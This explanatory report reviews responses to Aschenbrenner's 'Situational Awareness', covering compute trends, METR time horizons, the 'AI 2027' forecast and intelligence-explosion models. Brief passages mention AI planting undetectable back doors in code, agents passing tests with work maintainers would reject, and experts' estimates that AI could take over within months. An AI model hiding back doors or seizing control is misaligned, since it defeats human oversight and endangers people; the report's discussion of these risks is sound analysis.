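# Expert responses to forecasts of near-term AGI and calls for state-led AI development

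## The case for AGI by 2027 and a government project

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about the future of artificial intelligence. He argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and would far surpass human abilities by the end of the decade. He also expected the US government to take charge of building such systems once officials understood their military importance, and he thought it should. Forecasters, security analysts and AI safety researchers have responded since, often accepting either his forecast or his case for a government project but rejecting the other.

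Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At OpenAI he worked on the Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. The company fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, and OpenAI treated this as a leak of sensitive information. He then launched his own investment fund for AGI (artificial general intelligence) alongside the essay, so he has a financial interest in people believing the forecast.

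The forecast was not new, and *AI acceleration*, a piece in the newsletter Faster, Please!, credits the essay's spread mainly to its focus on national security and says Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI gave it credibility. Soon afterwards, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. The essay is unusually easy to argue with because Aschenbrenner put dates and quantities on most steps in his reasoning.

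### Terms

AGI here means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* suggests picturing the ten most competent people one knows combined into a single tireless worker who costs less than the minimum wage. Aschenbrenner counts a system as AGI if it could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

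Transformative AI is any AI whose effects on society are as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, whatever its design. AGI could exist for some years without being transformative if firms and governments were slow to use it.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Which goals the system should have is a separate question. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why espionage matters so much below.

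### The argument

Stripped down, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) rests on seven premises, the last of which doubles as its conclusion.

1. The computing power and algorithms behind AI will keep improving at about their recent pace.
2. If they do, AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027.
3. Automated researchers will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within a few years, perhaps within one.
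4. Alignment is hard, but researchers can solve it if the leading country has time to spare.
5. Whoever gets superintelligence first can dominate everyone else.
6. No treaty to slow down would hold while the race is close.
7. The US government will therefore run the effort, and it should.

In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computation that labs use to train their best models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. He combines the two as "effective compute", which he estimates rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He likens the change between the two models to a preschooler becoming a bright high-school student. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected two to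 three more orders of magnitude from bigger computers and one to three from algorithms. His best guess for the total was five, a hundred-thousandfold increase.

He adds to this the gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing a trained model's practical limits, for example by giving it tools or time to reason. The result would be less like a chatbot and more like a remote colleague who can work alone for weeks.

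Outsiders can measure growth in computing, but how much ability a given amount of computing produces is far less certain. To estimate that, Aschenbrenner relies on a comparison between AI models and schoolchildren, which he calls flawed. He also concedes that the error bars are large and that progress could stall if labs run out of text to train on.

*From AGI to Superintelligence* extends the argument beyond human-level AI. Once a single AI can do AI research, a lab can run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available in 2027 could support the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. The copies would not need robots or biology laboratories, because AI research happens on computers. He thinks they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. People in the field call this feedback loop an intelligence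 explosion.

The obstacle he takes most seriously is that experiments also need computing power, which the new researchers would not add. He therefore claims that about a millionfold increase in research effort would make research only ten times faster. If the last tenth of the job proved hard to automate, he would expect a delay of a couple of years, with superintelligence still arriving at the end of the decade.

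Alignment then becomes urgent. Labs steered the models of 2024 largely by having people rate their answers and training the models towards the answers people preferred. In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains why this must eventually fail: if a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, no human rater can tell whether the code contains a back door. He wants researchers to extend existing methods until they can trust systems somewhat smarter than people, then use those systems to work on aligning their successors. He is optimistic about the technical problem but worried about the pace. In a footnote he concedes that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan", though perhaps the only one available.

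His views on geopolitics follow from that need for time. A developer might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from making models stronger to making them safe. It can do this with a two-year lead over its rivals, but hardly with a two-month one.

Aschenbrenner also thinks superintelligence would be a weapon. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he points to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with perhaps a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

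If that is right, treaties look hopeless, because a country that secretly broke an AI agreement for a few months might gain a decisive advantage. The arms control of the 1980s, by contrast, left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. Aschenbrenner therefore puts diplomacy last. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would have it offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits.

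In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts a government-led AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, which he also calls The Project. He expects the US government to move as suddenly as it did in March 2020, when it went within weeks from playing down Covid to shutting the country and spending trillions. He thinks labs would merge more or less voluntarily, under something like the contracts that the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than come under outright public ownership. Others call this soft nationalisation, meaning that the state directs private companies by contract, law or pressure without owning them.

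He gives several reasons why only a government project would be enough. He argues that private companies cannot stop Chinese intelligence from stealing their model weights, and that one theft would wipe out the lead the safety plan depends on. He considers this reason almost sufficient by itself. He also objects to any chief executive holding what would amount to military command, and he doubts that competing labs could agree among themselves to slow down.

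### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner says his main claim about The Project is descriptive, that it will happen whether anyone likes it or not. Yet he also argues at length in the same chapter that it is the only sane option. In *Parting Thoughts*, which ends the essay, he advises that America must lead, the labs must put the national interest first, and the computing clusters must be on American soil. Elsewhere he urges labs to tighten security at once and to set aside a large share of their computing for alignment when the time comes. He also wants the Senate to confirm The Project's senior officials.

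A person can accept the forecast and reject the advice, or the reverse. Someone may expect the US government to seize control of AI and dread it, while someone who thinks AGI is decades away may still want labs to guard their secrets better. The forecast also supports the advice less than it appears to. If a government project is inevitable, there is no need to argue for one, only for starting early and running it well. If it is avoidable, telling officials that a race has begun may help to start that race.

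Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had a mixed response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's case. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he welcomed Aschenbrenner as a worthy opponent but called him dangerously over-optimistic about alignment and worried that his investment fund might make matters worse. Mowshowitz agreed almost entirely with him about security at the labs. He put the chance of some form of soft nationalisation at about 70% if the timeline was roughly right, but opposed any push to build AGI faster. He was also less sure than Aschenbrenner that officials would notice in time. He pointed out that the Covid response, which Aschenbrenner takes as a precedent, came well after it was too late, and that a government equally slow to respond to AI might no longer be in charge.

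### Which premises carry the weight

Unlike most other respondents, Mowshowitz also broke the essay into about forty claims, sorted them into five groups (capabilities, alignment, electrical power, security and international conflict) and asked what would happen to the other claims if each group turned out to be wrong.

The case depends almost entirely on AI capabilities. If AI does not soon reach the point where it accelerates its own development, it may still matter a great deal to the economy and to defence, but a few months' lead would not be decisive and no government would mount The Project. A delay from 2027 to 2029 would change little. Mowshowitz gave an 85% chance that inputs would keep growing for a while, but only about a 50% chance that this growth would produce roughly the abilities Aschenbrenner expects. Together, these imply a probability of a little over 40%, with no deadline.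 He stressed that he held these numbers loosely, but they show much more doubt about what the added computing would achieve than about whether it would be available.

If the alignment premise fails, by contrast, the race continues, but the reason for wanting to win it is gone. People persuade themselves that the problem is solved, or decide that the alternative is worse, and then someone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. Mowshowitz thought this case more likely. He put the chance of solving alignment at about 40% even with several years and other favourable conditions, and at perhaps 10% with little time.

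Those figures support Aschenbrenner on one point, that extra time helps a great deal. They also show that his case for racing holds only in a narrow range, where alignment is hard enough to need the additional months but can still be solved with them. If alignment is easier, the country has run the risks of a race unnecessarily, and if it is harder, the lead is not enough to prevent disaster.

The other groups of claims matter less, or only some of the claims in them matter. If the labs were already secure, that would be good news and would make government action less urgent. The claims about conflict are more complicated. If a workable agreement with China is possible, much of the case for The Project no longer holds, and Mowshowitz put the chance that no good deal was possible at only about 60%.

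Mowshowitz also corrected a misreading that the essay's martial tone encourages. Many readers conclude that Aschenbrenner thinks only the race matters and wants America to win it whatever the consequences. Mowshowitz showed him a draft, and Aschenbrenner confirmed that this was not his view. He believes that a close race almost certainly ends badly for everyone, and he wants the state to take over so that tighter security keeps rivals from catching up and the leading country can slow down. He would therefore agree with a critic who shows only that racing is dangerous. The dispute is over whether a government would really use its lead to improve safety, and whether trying to build a lead makes rivals race harder. Mowshowitz was not even convinced that The Project would move faster than companies competing for profit.

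### Who answered

Forecasters have examined the predicted dates for AGI and the trends behind them. Some reached similar dates, including Daniel Kokotajlo. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, says his scenario *AI 2027* reached over a million readers in its first few weeks. People who want AI development halted tend to agree that superintelligence may be near, and conclude that governments should jointly prohibit it until someone knows how to control it.

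Sceptics of fast change question the timeline or expect society to absorb the technology slowly. Kannegieter (2024) was an early example, arguing in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need closer scrutiny. Security and international relations scholars dispute the picture of a race with a single winner, and some propose deterrence instead, as *Superintelligence Strategy* did in 2025.

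Critics of concentrated power worry about what a government might do with a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly. *liberty by design* warns that automating the military and the executive branch without strengthening checks and balances could permanently end political freedom. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power among the tasks that people cannot leave for an aligned superintelligence to handle later.

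## Whether computing trends support the date

Aschenbrenner arrives at 2027 by adding the growth in computing power to the gains from better algorithms and "unhobbling", then judging how capable a model the total should produce. Critics have mostly accepted the growth rates but doubt that anyone can use them to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

### The sum

Raw compute is the number of arithmetic operations a lab performs to train a model. Aschenbrenner took his growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, gives only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, so most of the growth came from labs spending more money, as Aschenbrenner points out in *From GPT-4 to AGI*.

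GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its training took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. After t years, the rule predicts that the largest training run will take

2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5t) operations.

At the end of June 2025, t is 2.3, so the multiplier is 10^1.15, or about 14, and the prediction is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. For the end of 2027, the prediction is about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, about 250 times the figure for GPT-4.

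A better algorithm lets a lab train an equally good model with fewer operations, so it has the same effect as extra hardware. The longest record of this progress comes from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation required to reach a given score fell by a factor of about three each year. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but that estimate is less certain, partly because the leading labs no longer publish their methods.

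The two gains multiply, so together they amount to one order of magnitude a year. Four years at that rate gives four orders of magnitude, while Aschenbrenner's best guess is five. Counting the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 gives about five.

Unhobbling has no such record. Aschenbrenner says its effect is hard to measure on the same scale as the other two, but guesses that it matters at least about as much as either. His evidence is a list of examples. Getting a model to work through a maths problem step by step was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the raw GPT-4 model completed 5% of its tasks, the version that OpenAI released completed 20%, and the same model with better training and tools completed nearly 40%. Nathan Delisle, who audited the forecasts a year later, took these examples to mean that unhobbling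 adds another half an order of magnitude a year. That would bring the total to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, but the estimate for unhobbling is much less certain than the other two.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, redid Aschenbrenner's calculation with compute growing 4.1 times a year and algorithms contributing a further factor of 3, and got the second quarter of 2028. He was probably aiming at a higher point on Aschenbrenner's graph, because his growth rates are slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's. Together they give a factor of 12.3 a year, or 1.09 orders of magnitude, so five orders of magnitude would take 4.6 years and end in October 2027. A date in spring 2028 implies a target of about 5.6 orders of magnitude. Dalrymple had complained that the graph's dashed line ignored a slowdown in the trend, or even reversed it. He was joking about the difference of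 two quarters. His own most likely date was the third quarter of 2029, and his median was 2031.

Tamay Besiroglu, whose research on algorithmic progress Aschenbrenner cites, called the forecast very plausible. He had expected to give much lower odds for 2027 than Aschenbrenner, but when the two compared their odds, they were not far apart.

### How the inputs grew

In June 2025, Delisle compared the essay's numbers with public data and concluded that they roughly held. For raw compute, he put xAI's Grok 3 a third of an order of magnitude or slightly more above the essay's projection, and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models up to half an order of magnitude below it. Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was furthest behind, at 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the predicted 3 × 10²⁶. Delisle suggested that training overheads could multiply Behemoth's figure by two to six and bring it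 close to the projection. But GPT-4 had overheads too, and counting them would raise the projection.

His estimate for algorithms spreads the gains over the wrong length of time. He multiplied the gains from better training procedures, from models that use only some of their parts for each word, and from cleaner data, and got a factor of 3.5 under cautious assumptions and 10 under generous ones. He spread these over "15 months since GPT-4" and got 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, but the audit came 27 months after GPT-4. Over 27 months, the same gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, which is below the forecast. The labs presumably have unpublished methods that would raise the figure, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

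The essay also forecast how fast the industry behind the models would grow. The last column below gives the result after checking Delisle's arithmetic.

| Measure | Forecast for mid-2025 | What Delisle found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the largest training cluster | 300,000 | 100,000 to 150,000 | Two to three times too few |
| AI investment a year | $300 billion | About $320 billion of capital spending at four companies | On track, though some of it was not for AI |
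| AI chips shipped in the year | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million | At or below the low end |
| AI's share of advanced wafers at TSMC, the main chipmaker | Around 15% | 6 to 7% | Less than half |
| AI's share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3 to 2.9% | On track only if power under contract counts |

Delisle put the gap in cluster size at as little as 1.5 times, but 300,000 is twice 150,000. At the forecast rate of growth, the largest clusters were 7 to 12 months late. He also counted the wafer target as met, although by his own figures it was not.

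Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was harder to score. He expected a leading company's AI revenue to double every six months, passing $10 billion a year by early 2025 and reaching $20 to $40 billion by that December. Microsoft reported $13 billion in January 2025, but that figure combined several products. OpenAI didn't report $10 billion until around June, and Delisle judged revenue growth to be several months behind the forecast.

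Jamie Harris published a follow-up in March 2026. It deserves less weight because the AI model Claude wrote most of the analysis and another model, Gemini, checked it, while Harris supplied the prompts and framing. According to the follow-up, the clearest miss was revenue, which was $60 billion a year compared with a forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026, though that deadline was still a few months away.

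The inputs grew at roughly the predicted pace, though the biggest projects were up to a year late. A year's delay would matter little to the larger argument. Delisle himself warned that infrastructure does not guarantee capable models, and most of the critics object on this point.

### An axis that assumes the conclusion

The graph at the centre of the forecast has two vertical scales. The left-hand scale shows effective compute, whose growth over time people can estimate. The right-hand scale shows human stages, from a preschooler to an AI researcher. Estimates of compute growth can't be used to date AGI until someone decides how much effective compute is needed to match an AI researcher.

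Aschenbrenner matched GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 to children of different ages, then assumed that another equal increase in effective compute would bring an equal jump in ability. But the compute scale on his chart doesn't show how much compute is needed to match an AI researcher. The same straight line would reach that level two years later if it required two orders of magnitude more compute than he assumed, and sooner if it required less.

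Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, objected to the graph's labels but not to its straight line. He wrote that AGI by 2027 is plausible because people are too ignorant to rule it out, having no idea how far up the scale human-level research lies. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, also expected the trend in models to continue but said that the labels on the right-hand axis presuppose the conclusion. He thought all three models had far more stored knowledge than a high-schooler and less ability to deal with unfamiliar problems than a preschooler. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, complained that the essay never defines intelligence. He considered GPT-4 well above a high-schooler in some respects and well below in others, and doubted that averaging the two meant much.

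Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, called the argument invalid but did not dispute that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. This is reasonable, since a date can be right even if an argument for it is bad. But the flaw does mean that the growth rates cannot justify much confidence in 2027 over 2025 or 2035.

In Aschenbrenner's defence, people who trusted the trend have often predicted AI progress better than those who doubted it. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well AI would score by June 2022 on MATH, a test of high-school competition problems. The best models scored about 50%, above the top of the forecasters' range, and machine-learning researchers had been even more pessimistic. This is good evidence that more computing brings more ability, but it does not show how much computing AI would need to match an AI researcher.

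Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem extends beyond this graph because no measure of AI ability has a sound vertical axis. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether one more point on an AI benchmark is the same increase in ability anywhere on its scale. A straight line on such a graph may therefore reflect the choice of scale as much as the pace of progress.

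OpenAI later confirmed Yudkowsky's point. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a history of how well the company's models predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that nobody on Earth had predicted at which scores each ability would appear.

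### Which obstacles remain

Kannegieter, writing in Lawfare in August 2024, gave more concrete reasons to expect the trend to fall short. He argued that models could not reason about anything far from their training data. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers right, and the best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people average 84%. Nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. Good public text might also run out by around 2028, and experts had never written down much of what they know.

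Later results have refuted his claim about reasoning. In 2026, after OpenAI had spent more than a year testing its models on open problems in mathematics, a new model began producing groundbreaking results. Because the problems were open, the training data contained no answers for the model to copy.

A shortage of training text has not stopped progress either. OpenAI's loss figures show that its underlying models stalled for a long time, but the company made up for this by training models to reason, and the underlying models began improving again in 2026.

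Unreliability remains a problem. In March 2026, METR examined code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

Kannegieter worried that an AI system doing research with even a small error rate would build one mistake on another. His worry is justified if the system never checks its work. At 98% accuracy per step, it would get only about half of 34-step jobs right. But models in 2026 complete much longer jobs, which they could not do without correcting many of their errors.

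The objection that has held up best concerns AlphaGo, which became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. Aschenbrenner hoped that language models could learn in a similar way once human text ran out. Kannegieter noticed that the speaker in a talk Aschenbrenner cites warns against this comparison, because most work, unlike Go, has no clear winner.

Progress since then fits that warning. Models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI because an AI researcher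 has to decide which experiments are worth running.

### How *AI 2027* reached its date

In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its timeline starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%.

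The first version of the forecast estimated how long a horizon AI would need to replace a lab's best programmers, and when the trend would reach that length. A second version estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added time for each way in which real work is harder. Both versions allowed for AI speeding up the research.

The date depends heavily on whether the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. The forecast gave considerable weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The reasoning was that someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two might require more.

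A physicist who writes as titotal attacked this assumption in June 2025, in what became the best-known technical critique of the model. If the first doubling takes d months, then all the later ones together with it take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d months.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it is at the start. AI's present ability therefore hardly affects the forecast date. To reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, a model that starts at one hour takes 31 months. A model that starts at one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, takes only 10 months longer. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the weaker model would reach 2,000 hours more than four years after the stronger one.

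This criticism shows that much of the speed the model appeared to derive was built into its assumptions, though it does not show that the doublings stay the same length. Aschenbrenner's labels have the same flaw, since in both cases the date depends heavily on something the data did not establish at the time.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, rebuilt its model in December 2025 and pushed back its estimate for fully automated programming by about three years. Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the new model to eight parameters in February 2026. METR published his result, which was that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

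The group shortened its timelines again in November 2026, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's own contribution. According to Omni's Swedish news report *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. In under two years, the forecast had moved several years later and then most of the way back. The group was right to respond to evidence, but swings this large suggest that nobody should rely heavily on any single version.

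### Time horizons on tests and at work

METR's later measurements support a faster trend. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 196 days (about 6.4 months) over the whole period since GPT-2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

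Aschenbrenner expected that by the end of 2027 an AI colleague would be able to work alone for weeks. The 27-hour horizon is a little over three working days. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks in May 2027 and a working month that September, which puts his forecast on schedule by this measure.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) explained why its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The set it used before November had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so few were left to test the limits of a model that could do most of them. Changing the shape of the fitted curve could also lower the estimates for recent models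 by up to 35%.

Errors like these matter less for the trend than for any one model, because a factor-of-two mistake moves a date by only one doubling time. A more serious doubt is that success on the tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges most of these differences from ordinary work, and the November update added more open-ended tasks.

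OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their horizon on real research at the company was therefore about three hours, perhaps a ninth of the best result on METR's tests. The two numbers measure different things, and OpenAI had to estimate both task length and success, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to noise. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

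Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such figures as evidence that *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's chart badly exaggerate what AI can do. He finds that the length of task agents at OpenAI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection implies.

Naam is right about the level, but the trend is less clear. In March, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could do at a fixed and fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. If the tasks they can do in real work are one-ninth as long as those in the tests, but lengthen at the same rate, real work is only a little over three doublings behind, or about a year at the November pace. If they lengthen more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay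 keeps growing. A few months of data from one company are not enough to show which is happening.

Other measures also point to faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. This acceleration could be a single shift to a faster rate, whereas in *AI 2027* each doubling takes less time than the last.

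### What the pretraining record adds

Pachocki's figures bear more directly on Aschenbrenner's sum because they cover only pretraining, the part of training that Aschenbrenner counted most carefully. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures this loss on a portion of its own code that it keeps out of the training data.

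GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. These scores mean that the models typically gave the right token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively. The models differ enormously in what they can do, even though the differences in probability look small. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70 and says it does not know what they will be.

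The timing of recent gains is odd if progress is steady. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

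By Aschenbrenner's calculation, effective compute should have grown by nearly three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Some of that growth may have gone into making models cheaper, as OpenAI's price for GPT-4-level performance had already fallen four- to sixfold by the time he wrote. But most of the improvement people noticed in those years came from unhobbling. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), for example, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

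AI thus kept roughly to Aschenbrenner's schedule, though for most of the period the progress came from unhobbling, the one term he could not quantify. This supports his judgement, since he had insisted that unhobbling mattered as much as the other terms, but it weakens the claim that extrapolating straight trend lines is enough to predict progress.

Explanations for the sudden drop in 2026 differ. OpenAI attributes it mostly to its long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, uses public information to give a similar account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then succeeded and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape is an artefact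 of measurement. OpenAI has changed how it divides text into tokens since GPT-4, and its test set is small.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress in 2024 and 2025.

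### What forecasters expect

Aschenbrenner's date was much earlier than AI researchers typically predicted when he published it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave later dates when asked about jobs. Kannegieter cites 2060 for automating AI research and some time in the 2100s for automating all human labour. He adds that researchers who expected fast progress may have been more likely to respond.

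Researchers forecast that machines would be better than people at every task by 2047 but would not be able to do every job until the 2100s. This gap is a reason for caution, because a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the researchers had apparently not worked out a consistent view. They also answered before reasoning models existed, and their colleagues had already predicted much slower progress on the MATH test than occurred.

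More recent forecasts come from individuals and small groups who follow AI closely, so they do not show how far opinion across the field has moved. When the essay came out, a prediction market that Mowshowitz ran gave a 33% chance of an AI "drop-in worker" by the end of 2027. In November 2026, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

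Mowshowitz also warned against the opposite mistake, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a realistic possibility. He thought some people were now doing this, even though small changes in an accelerating trend can move a date a long way.

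## Whether automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to produce superintelligence within a few years, perhaps within one. Even if he is right that AI will do an AI researcher's job by 2027, superintelligence could take longer than he expects, because the automated researchers might run short of chips or good ideas.

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Fast progress counts as an explosion only if it speeds up because AI does the research. Doubling capability every six months for ten years would be enormous progress but not an explosion, because the doubling time would stay the same.

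Progress can also speed up because better models bring in revenue, which labs use to buy more chips. This is a feedback loop too, but it depends on sales and chip production rather than on automated research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This acceleration came partly from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

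In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish intelligence explosions by what the AI improves: software alone, software and chips, or software, chips and the speed of chip production. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the same routes in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Aschenbrenner's timetable depends on software, which a lab can change without waiting for a factory. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that improving a model's pretraining takes months, while developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

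### A simple model of the loop

Suppose software quality S grows as some power r of all the research done so far, R:

S = R^r

Suppose also that the speed of research is proportional to S, because better software lets a lab run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Doubling the total research makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, but the researchers now work twice as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

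2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, all the doublings together take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months, after which the equation gives infinite software quality. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

| r | Second doubling, if the first takes 6 months | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
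|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 20 months |
| 1.1 | 5.6 months | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 6.5 months | 7.2 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 511 years |

Progress explodes in this model only if r is above 1. It would be very hard to measure r precisely enough to tell, because values of 1.1 and 0.9 give second doublings less than a month apart, and estimates of AI ability are often wrong by far more than that. Ord adds that even good measurements over a limited period could neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns to research may change later.

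The model simplifies AI progress by treating software quality as a single number and holding r constant however many discoveries researchers have already made. It assumes that automated researchers never need more chips for experiments or help from people. It also assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately, whereas a lab has to train a new AI model before that model can help design the next one.

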